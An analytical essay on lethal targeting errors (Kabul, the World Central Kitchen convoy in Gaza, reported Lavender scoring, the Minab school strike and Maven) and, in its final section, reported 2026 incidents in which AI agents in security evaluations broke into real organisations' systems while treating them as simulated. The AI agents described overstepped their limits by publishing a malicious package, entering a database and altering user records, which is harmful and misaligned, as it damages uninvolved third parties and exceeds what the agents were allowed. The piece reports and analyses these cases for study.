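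Human Rights Watch (2021) considers the newspapers' findings compelling evidence that the strike team failed to take all feasible steps to avoid the error. If so, the strike conflicted with the duty to verify a target. Human Rights Watch also criticised the Pentagon for publishing so little. That secrecy makes the legal question hard for outsiders to settle, because what was feasible depends partly on the classified intelligence. Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody, although Said had left them free to discipline people. After the Kunduz strike, where equipment had also failed, the military disciplined 16 people.

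Just Security's critique is sympathetic to the people in the cell but criticises the methods they had learned. After twenty years of air strikes in Afghanistan, they had no routine for challenging a first impression, no reliable record of aid offices and no one assigned to look hard for children. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the military had heard Said's recommendations many times after earlier incidents. Both judgements of the strike can be right, since sincere people can follow a bad procedure. Said partly conceded the critics' point by recommending changes to the procedure.

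The larger disagreement is over whether the lesson applies beyond hurried self-defence strikes. Said limited it to those, and McKenzie likewise refused to draw conclusions about planned strikes. Uruzgan is a reason to doubt that limit, because the teams there also let reports of children weaken as they were passed to the person who decided. But two cases cannot show how often the method fails. Reporters could reconstruct Ahmadi's day because he died in a capital city full of journalists and security cameras, and most drone killings in remote provinces get no such inquiry.

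McKenzie described a strike in Nangarhar province, carried out two days before the one in Kabul, as a success that had killed a key planner of attacks. When a reporter at the same briefing asked whether the Pentagon would review that strike too, its press secretary, John Kirby, said no.

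## Gaza, April 2024: the World Central Kitchen convoy and machine-scored target lists

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli brigade in Gaza watched three cars, became convinced that they carried Hamas militants, and destroyed them one after another with drones. The cars belonged to World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity, and the strikes killed seven people. Like the hospital in Kunduz, the charity had told the military where it would be, but the people who ordered the strikes did not know this. Two days later, journalists reported that Israel had also used software called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza as a possible militant. The official findings on the convoy do not attribute the strikes to Lavender or any similar system.

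A retired major general, Yoav Har-Even, completed the Israeli military's inquiry in less than 72 hours. *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), a short statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), summarises his findings. Australia, which lost a citizen in the strikes, appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to review Israel's response. His *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), released by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), is much fuller. Binskin had no investigative powers, but he watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video. The video had no sound, so he could not hear what the operators said about what they saw.

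### Where knowledge of the route stopped

WCK planned its movements with an Israeli liaison office for aid in Gaza. Its requests listed the vehicles, the staff (with photographs) and a detailed route. The office passed approved plans to Southern Command, the regional military headquarters. On 1 April, about eight hired trucks were to carry food from a jetty to a warehouse in Deir el-Balah, escorted by WCK's cars. A senior Israeli commander was at the jetty that day.

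Southern Command had an order for the delivery that dealt mainly with the jetty. The convoy's movements were in an annex, which the command distributed separately several hours later. The Israeli inquiry found that these details never got from the higher levels of Southern Command to the brigade and the drone operator. Binskin left open whether people had failed to send the annex or to read it. An officer who had read only the main order could have known that food was arriving without knowing which cars would accompany it.

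### From one gunman to three cars

The convoy waited for permission to leave the jetty and travelled after dark. At a WCK site on the way, local guards climbed onto the trucks, and one of them fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, saw this on the drone video and judged that Hamas might be hijacking the convoy.

His suspicion was reasonable. Hamas had hijacked trucks before, and the liaison office said it would have refused a request for armed guards. But a guard hired to protect the trucks from looters might also fire into the air. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) says that WCK staff had hired armed guards to keep looters away because the convoy was running late. Binskin doubted that anyone would establish how armed men came to be there, since WCK took great care to keep its security staff unarmed. He could not rule out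 that the charity had unknowingly hired a firm with links to Hamas.

At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, including two to four gunmen, moved around the escort cars for about ten minutes. The brigade classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked to strike the cars. Higher command refused because the cars were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander barred further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. As people got into the cars, a drone operator reported that a WCK driver was putting a gun into one of the vehicles. The military recognised the report as a mistake when it studied the video the next morning.

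The guards' car then drove north, while WCK's three cars drove west towards the coast. One drone followed the guards for about three minutes, until up to four gunmen got out and entered another warehouse. The brigade gave up on targeting them because they went inside too quickly.

The gunmen who got out of the northbound car may have been all the gunmen the brigade had seen earlier. If so, the only remaining evidence of a weapon in WCK's cars was the operator's mistaken report. Binskin gives no time for the sighting in the north, so it is unclear whether anyone could have compared the number of gunmen in the two sightings before the first missile hit. The IDF statement of April 2024 did not mention the northbound car and said only that a commander had "mistakenly assumed" that the gunmen were in the accompanying vehicles.

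Brigade staff decided that the cars were permissible targets once they left the warehouse. Har-Even told Binskin that the staff had misinterpreted the division commander's direction. The cars were also in a zone where a strike needed the division commander's approval.

The cars had WCK logo stickers on their roofs, but the Israeli inquiry found that the drone operators could not see them at night. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects this and says the military had "full visual clarity" of clearly marked vehicles. Video quality alone cannot settle the dispute, because a camera can show people and cars clearly without showing a printed logo. Binskin recommended markers that work day and night.

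### Three hits in four minutes

The first missile hit at 23:09. Two survivors ran to the second car, which was also armoured. About two minutes later a missile hit that car, and two survivors reached the third, which had no armour. The last missile killed everyone in the third car. Binskin thinks one person probably died in the first car, two in the second and four in the third, so stopping after the first hit would probably have saved six lives.

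The brigade's strike cell was supposed to identify each car again before firing on it. It did not do this for the second and third cars, which the Israeli inquiry called a violation of procedures and the rules of engagement. Neither the Israeli findings nor Binskin's report records what the officers thought when they saw people running between the cars. They probably took them for militants trying to escape. But militants and aid workers would both run from a burning car to the nearest intact one, so the running was almost no help in telling them apart. It gave officers who were already certain no particular reason to reconsider, and they may have taken it as a link between the next car and the supposed militants. A rule requiring a new identification, like the no-strike check at Kunduz, applies even when no one has doubts.

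### The calls to the charity

While the convoy was driving to the warehouse, the strike cell told the liaison office about the armed men, and the office tried to reach WCK. The IDF says it tried unsuccessfully to verify who was in the cars throughout about half an hour of tracking.

Binskin describes a slower and more complicated exchange. The liaison office could not reach the convoy but did reach WCK's headquarters in the United States, which messaged a staff member at the warehouse on WhatsApp. The staff member replied that the guards had "fake guns". Headquarters told the liaison office that it had reached its team and would address the guns after the delivery.

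That answer was wrong about the guns, but it suggested the gunmen were WCK's guards rather than hijackers. Binskin could not establish the exact times, and the exchange seems to have continued after missiles hit the cars. Failure to get an answer was also weak evidence of a hijacking, just as the airliner's silence in 1988 had been weak evidence of an attack. Binskin thought direct communication with the team would probably have cleared up the confusion quickly.

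### Discipline and the decision not to prosecute

The chief of the general staff dismissed the fire support commander and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, from their posts. He formally reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. Binskin concluded that the military had not knowingly attacked WCK and that confirmation bias had probably compounded its errors. He also raised British press reports that a senior brigade officer involved in the strikes had signed a letter calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza, but left the matter to the Military Advocate General, Israel's senior military lawyer.

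On 19 August 2026 the IDF announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. The chief military prosecutor made the decision in place of the Military Advocate General, who knew one of the people involved. The prosecutor found serious failures in the identification but no reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct, citing the "sequence of suspicious indicators" and the wider circumstances.

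The announcement partly attributes the mistaken belief to the cars' departure from the agreed route. Binskin's findings contradict this. Har-Even told him that investigators discovered the departure only later and that it had played no part in the strike. Binskin also found that the brigade had decided to attack before the cars turned south instead of returning to the WCK site as planned. Moreover, officers who did not have the agreed route could not have noticed a departure from it.

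World Central Kitchen says the decision "conflates different timelines and events" and shifts the blame. It maintains that the military knew the aid workers' identities and movements and knew they were unarmed. Parts of the military had the names and the plan, but according to the official findings, the brigade did not. The charity's founder, José Andrés, said the attack had proceeded "systematically, car by car" (Chatelle, 2026, *Israel slammed for closing probe*). He describes the order of the hits accurately, but a strike team that wrongly believed all three cars held militants could have fired in the same order.

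World Central Kitchen wants an independent commission. Australia, Canada and Britain called the decision "shameful" in DFAT's *Joint statement*. Polish prosecutors are conducting their own investigation and have asked Israel for materials, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026). Legal Action Worldwide (2026), a legal charity, objected that even the military's own inquiry had shown that commanders failed to follow orders.

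Neither the Israeli findings from 2024 and 2026 nor Binskin's report mentions an AI system. Har-Even confirmed to Binskin that the brigade had used only the drone operators' video to identify the gunmen as Hamas.

### How Lavender reportedly scores people

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. According to the officers, the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above the army's threshold became a potential target.

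Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about software "for finding new terrorists". The organization believes the software was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. It used positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers supply examples of suspected militants and a much larger set of people whose status they have not established, but no confirmed civilians. The software finds features that are more common among the suspects and searches for them in everyone else.

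A book by Unit 8200's commander suggests possible features for scoring people, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Several such features can add up to a high score without being independent evidence. A militant's brother may share a chat group with him, appear in his photographs and call the same people, all because they are brothers. War also makes some features less informative, because people who flee bombing change addresses and lose phones whether or not they are militants. Without access to the software, outsiders cannot tell which features Lavender used or whether it corrected for these problems.

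The officers said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked militants' relatives, police officers, civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", which would make the software more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

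### How many names would be wrong

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence, Abraham reports. One senior officer said that the list had reached 37,000 names at its peak. If the error rate applied to the whole list, the number of wrong names would be

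$$37{,}000 \times 0.10 = 3{,}700$$

That is only about one in every 620 residents of Gaza, so the problem is scale, as it was with the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

If the staff checked 300 names, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The moving threshold matters more than this sampling error. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 names passed the original threshold with 10 per cent wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 with 25 per cent wrong. The longer list would contain 6,250 wrong names. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, and affiliated people may include some who do not fight and are not lawful targets.

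The number of wrong names also doesn't measure deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a family home could kill many people who were not on it. The officers disagreed about how long the army bombed junior suspects. One said it stopped after a week or two, while another said that a few weeks into the war, the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems.

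The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Listening to the phone user's voice could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. The officer said that passed-on phones caused most of Lavender's mistakes. He still trusted the statistical method more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument against relying on angry people, but it does not justify a check that misses phones passed to other men.

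### The Israeli denial

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and to assess the expected harm to civilians case by case.

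Even if those directives existed, officers could have ignored them under pressure to produce more targets, so the reply does not disprove the officers' accounts of what happened in practice. The IDF's denial that it uses predictive software is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which the officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. But the officer also said that people make the final decisions.

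Human Rights Watch considers this kind of scoring unsuitable for identifying lawful targets, partly because the law presumes people are civilians. It could not document when or where the army had used the tools, or what other intelligence its officers had consulted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems. The army's records of who reviewed each name, for how long and with what evidence would be especially useful, because the dispute is largely about what officers did after Lavender produced a score.

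## Minab, February 2026: a school listed as a military building

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake came from a database entry that listed the building as part of a naval base, which had been true in 2013, whereas in Kabul and Gaza drone operators had followed cars and misread what they saw. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nearly everything known about how planners chose the target comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

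### From naval compound to school

The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images from 2013 show roads connecting the school building to the rest of the base, but by September 2016 a partition separated them, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive. The Washington Post's analysis, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies a play area on Google Earth by 2017. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* reports that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that its walls were now blue and pink. It also describes three public entrances and a sports field marked on the asphalt.

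It is unclear when the first pupils arrived, but a Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and had been online for years. The Business Standard republished the investigation as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Accounts differ on how easily an analyst could have recognised the school from above. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the changes in the images as subtle. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September. In that account, an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assembly. A barracks can also have a football pitch, but a wall on the side facing the base and three gates on to the street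 are harder to explain, and anyone who compared the 2013 and 2018 images would have seen that something had changed.

One analyst apparently did record the changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to Erfan. The Decoder gives the same account but credits the Los Angeles Times instead of Bloomberg. The two accounts may come from the same reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

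### From the label to the missiles

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, sent Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school building as military. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the newspaper that Central Command officers used the outdated data to create coordinates for the strike. In March the investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information, or why nobody had double-checked the old data. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a fuller version of the article, offers the partial explanation that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had given Iran's navy low priority. An analyst would have had little reason to reopen the file on a small naval compound.

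Former officers described the usual procedure to Albergotti. A fixed site like this one would be a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people check the targets again. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The officers did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for the Minab site, and their account of normal practice is weak evidence of what happened in the hurried days before this war.

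The missiles at Minab apparently hit the building the planners had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. At Kunduz, by contrast, the gunship crew had the correct coordinates but fired on a different building.

The first missile struck between 10:00 and 10:45, when 170 to 264 pupils were at school. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and a second missile then hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles, while Erfan's summary lists two hitting the school and its grounds. Either way, it matters whether anyone checked the result of the first hit before the next missile arrived. The Israeli strike cell that attacked the aid convoy in Gaza was required to re-identify each car and did not. If planners programmed all the Minab missiles in advance, there may have been no step at which anyone was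 supposed to check.

President Trump said Iran had struck the school, but the United States was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and a video showed one hitting the naval base next door. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, according to a July report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The number of dead

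Early counts came from Iranian authorities or from reporters during the first weeks of the war. Michigan Public (2026), a radio station, carried NPR's figure, and Egypt Independent gave Iranian state media's count. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted UN and Iranian officials. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) includes the two most detailed counts, one from Minab's prosecutor and one from a UN fact-finding mission.

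| Who counted | Dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175, most of them children | The Irish Times |
| NPR, March | At least 165 civilians | Michigan Public |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | Livingstone |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Egypt Independent |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | Shalev |
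| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | Shalev |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's full breakdown adds up to 155 rather than 156. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in this strike and another in the town of Lamerd. The Lamerd strike killed 22, which leaves 156 for the school. The detailed counts therefore agree to within a person or two, and a total of about 156 is better supported than 175. The prosecutor's and the mission's counts may not be independent, because the mission could have used the prosecutor's list.

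### How one label can look like agreement

By the time a commander sees a target like this one, a DIA record, Central Command's target list and a digital map may all label the building as military. If the list took its label from the DIA and the map took its label from the list, only the DIA ever judged what the building was, so the matching labels don't corroborate each other.

Suppose that four offices examine a building separately and each gets it wrong one time in twenty. The chance that all four make the same mistake is

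$$0.05^4 \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. If one office examines the building and the other three copy its answer, the chance that all four are wrong is still one in twenty. The reviewer sees four matching labels in both situations.

A program that copies the DIA's label will show "naval base" whether the building is now a barracks or a school. So for someone who already knows the DIA's label, the copy has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change their mind.

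Copying can also hide how old the information is, because a database record may include the date of its last review but the coordinates copied from it do not. People then carefully choose a weapon, plan its route and estimate the damage, all on the assumption that the label is correct. The file grows without anyone having looked at the building again. Just Security warned that if Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, took in old DIA codes without checking them, it may have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

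Recent satellite images, the school's website or the analyst's 2019 note could have exposed the error, because each would have looked different if the building had still been a barracks.

### Warnings, pace and staffing

Some officials knew parts of the target data were old. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. Three sources told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources thought this decision had directly contributed to the strike.

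These sources describe a decision about old entries in general, and nobody has shown that a warning was specifically about this school. The number of entries with alerts is also unclear. If most had them, an alert on the Minab entry would not have made it stand out.

Re-verifying the list would have been a large but feasible job. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, checking all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A few dozen analysts could have finished in two days. They could also have started months earlier, because buildings stay in place.

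In the weeks before the war, officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, and an error in one of every 200 entries would produce five wrong targets that day.

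The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. According to Erfan's summary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders had reduced them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Even ten people could not have examined every target closely in the last few days, but they could have started with the sites most likely to have civilians nearby. A military compound in the middle of a town would have been an obvious candidate.

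### What Maven did and did not do

The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources and can propose and rank targets. According to Albergotti, work that once took users hours or days now takes minutes of clicking and dragging. The system also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarise documents. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

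People have since made three different claims about Maven's part in the strike, and the evidence for them is unequal.

The claim that Maven recommended the school site is secondhand. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes it to Bloomberg, but Erfan's much longer summary of Bloomberg's investigation does not mention it, although it would have suited the headline. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was one of them.

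Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that people had built the target list and were to blame. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials also told reporters that an AI error was an unlikely cause. The officials may want to protect a programme they value, but the DIA's old label is enough to explain how the building got on to a list, even if no software was involved. Both sides could be partly right if Maven recommended a site that people had labelled years before.

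David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was probably right, but that person may have been approving a target that software proposed.

**Maven sped up the approval of a target that people had made.** This claim has the best support. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and Albergotti, who thinks AI has been wrongly blamed, also says it saved this time. Nobody seems to deny it, though Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. How long anyone spent on the Minab entry is unknown. If software saves three hours of copying, people have more time to look at pictures, unless commanders use those hours to add targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

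Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, though adding a feature after an accident doesn't show that the company had promised it before.

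Palantir's denial and the staff's complaint can both be true, and together they are more worrying than either alone. If Maven did not check for stale data, its users could not infer anything about the school from the absence of a warning. The crew of the USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in 2024, when they relied on the absence of a friendly signal without knowing that their receiver was unreliable.

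CNN's report that a platform had built-in alerts complicates this claim. That platform may not have been Maven, or the alerts may have marked an entry as old without comparing it with newer images. If staff saw an alert on the Minab entry and ignored it, the software had worked as it should.

Erfan reports that investigators named overreliance on AI as one factor in the strike, alongside outdated intelligence and staffing cuts, though the article's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI. Albergotti makes the fair counterpoint that software able to search the internet might have found the school, though it would have had to be told to search.

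### The unpublished inquiry and the UN's finding

A preliminary US assessment found in March that American forces were at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

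Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report from the same month that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. On 23 October, EconoTimes described the inquiry as unpublished, and as of early December 2026 there is no known report of its release.

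The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on Minab, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission considered the school clearly identifiable. It also concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

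In the first weeks after the strike, Just Security thought a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed. It mainly considered the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, and nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission relied on recklessness and a different offence, indiscriminate attack. Its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and it cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes.

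Just Security argued that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN later reported a general warning that many entries were old, which falls short of that. The warning would be more useful in a case for dereliction of duty under US military law. Just Security considered this the more realistic charge because a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone had neglected a known duty.

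### Belgrade, 1999

Old data had misled American planners before. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. It had the agency's street address but not its position, so an officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets and mistakenly chose the embassy's location.

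Just Security mentions the outdated map reportedly used in that strike, but the military's databases were also out of date. They still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so when staff checked whether the target was a protected building, they found no listing for one there. This seemed to confirm the officer's estimate, but the check would have given the same result for any building that had changed hands since the last update.

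The planners of the Belgrade strike had the wrong location for a real military target, and they missed the error because their records were out of date. At Minab, the target itself came from an outdated record. In both cases somebody had information that could have prevented the strike. An intelligence officer doubted the Belgrade location and called colleagues about it before the attack, but the mission went ahead. The analyst who noticed the Minab school in 2019 left a note where the planners would not see it. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but China never accepted that the strike on its embassy was an accident.

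### Maven's first years, in Syria and Somalia

Earlier strikes had also raised questions about Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, covers the system's early use, when it mainly detected objects in drone video. US forces introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance cameras were pointed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm labourers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, whom they were driving home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the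 Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. The commander had to judge that during a dangerous raid. A more sensitive detector finds more threats but also more farm workers going home, so the later identification step matters more.

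For Somalia, Shabibi compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures:

| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

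Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and other changes account for the remaining 19. Maven could have contributed to both groups of deaths, because faster detection can produce more strikes, but so could a decision in Washington to fight harder.

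Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a requirement of "near certainty" for strikes there. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without new software.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes may also be partly luck. The share rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the true rate had stayed the same and strikes were independent of each other, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time.

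Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, and the figures support that. They do not show that Maven increased it, and according to the investigation, other factors contributed. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can make that comparison.

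## AI agents that took real networks for a simulation, 2026

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been falsely told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Like the planners of the Minab strike, they started with wrong information from someone else. Over the following hours, the models encountered signs that it was wrong.

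The damage was to computers and data, but the models left a written record of nearly every step. Researchers could also replay a run from the middle with altered evidence to see whether the model would act differently, which nobody can do with a strike cell.

### The exercise and its open connection

Each incident began in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were connected. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could search. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying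 out each action without human help, for 10 to 34 hours per run.

Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI reported in July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models had an open connection, so they did not need to escape. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In September it published a report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth that the first search had missed.

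| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | How it described the outside systems | What it did to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way on to the internet early on | Simulated | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one outside system |
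| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered a company's user records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's data |

Only two of the four models mistook the real internet for a simulation. The other two assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise.

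### How Mythos 5 explained the signs away

Mythos 5 correctly believed that the network where it started was artificial, but when it reached the real internet, it believed that was artificial too. Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and at its 81st action Mythos 5 wrote that the registration page of PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

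Anthropic reported two of the model's reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. The model did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections as secure, and the systems showed the year as 2026. Neither was good evidence. A model's training data end some time before people use it, so it should expect later dates and unfamiliar names on the real internet too.

The model also interpreted evidence that the network was real as evidence of an impressive simulation. After finding many real web domains, it described "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It even looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, which few exercises would require.

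A perfect replica of the internet would look exactly like the internet, so nothing Mythos 5 saw could have refuted that theory. However, somebody would have had to build the replica, and each new realistic detail made it less plausible that a testing firm had done so. Suppose the prompt justified 99 per cent confidence in a simulation, and the model then saw ten independent signs, each only twice as likely on the real internet. The odds that the internet was real would have become

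$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^{10} \approx 10$$

or about ten to one in favour. The signs in the run were not all independent, but there were far more than ten of them over nearly 1,900 actions.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise signs that a system was real. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions, called it simulated in 72 per cent and did not address the question in the rest.

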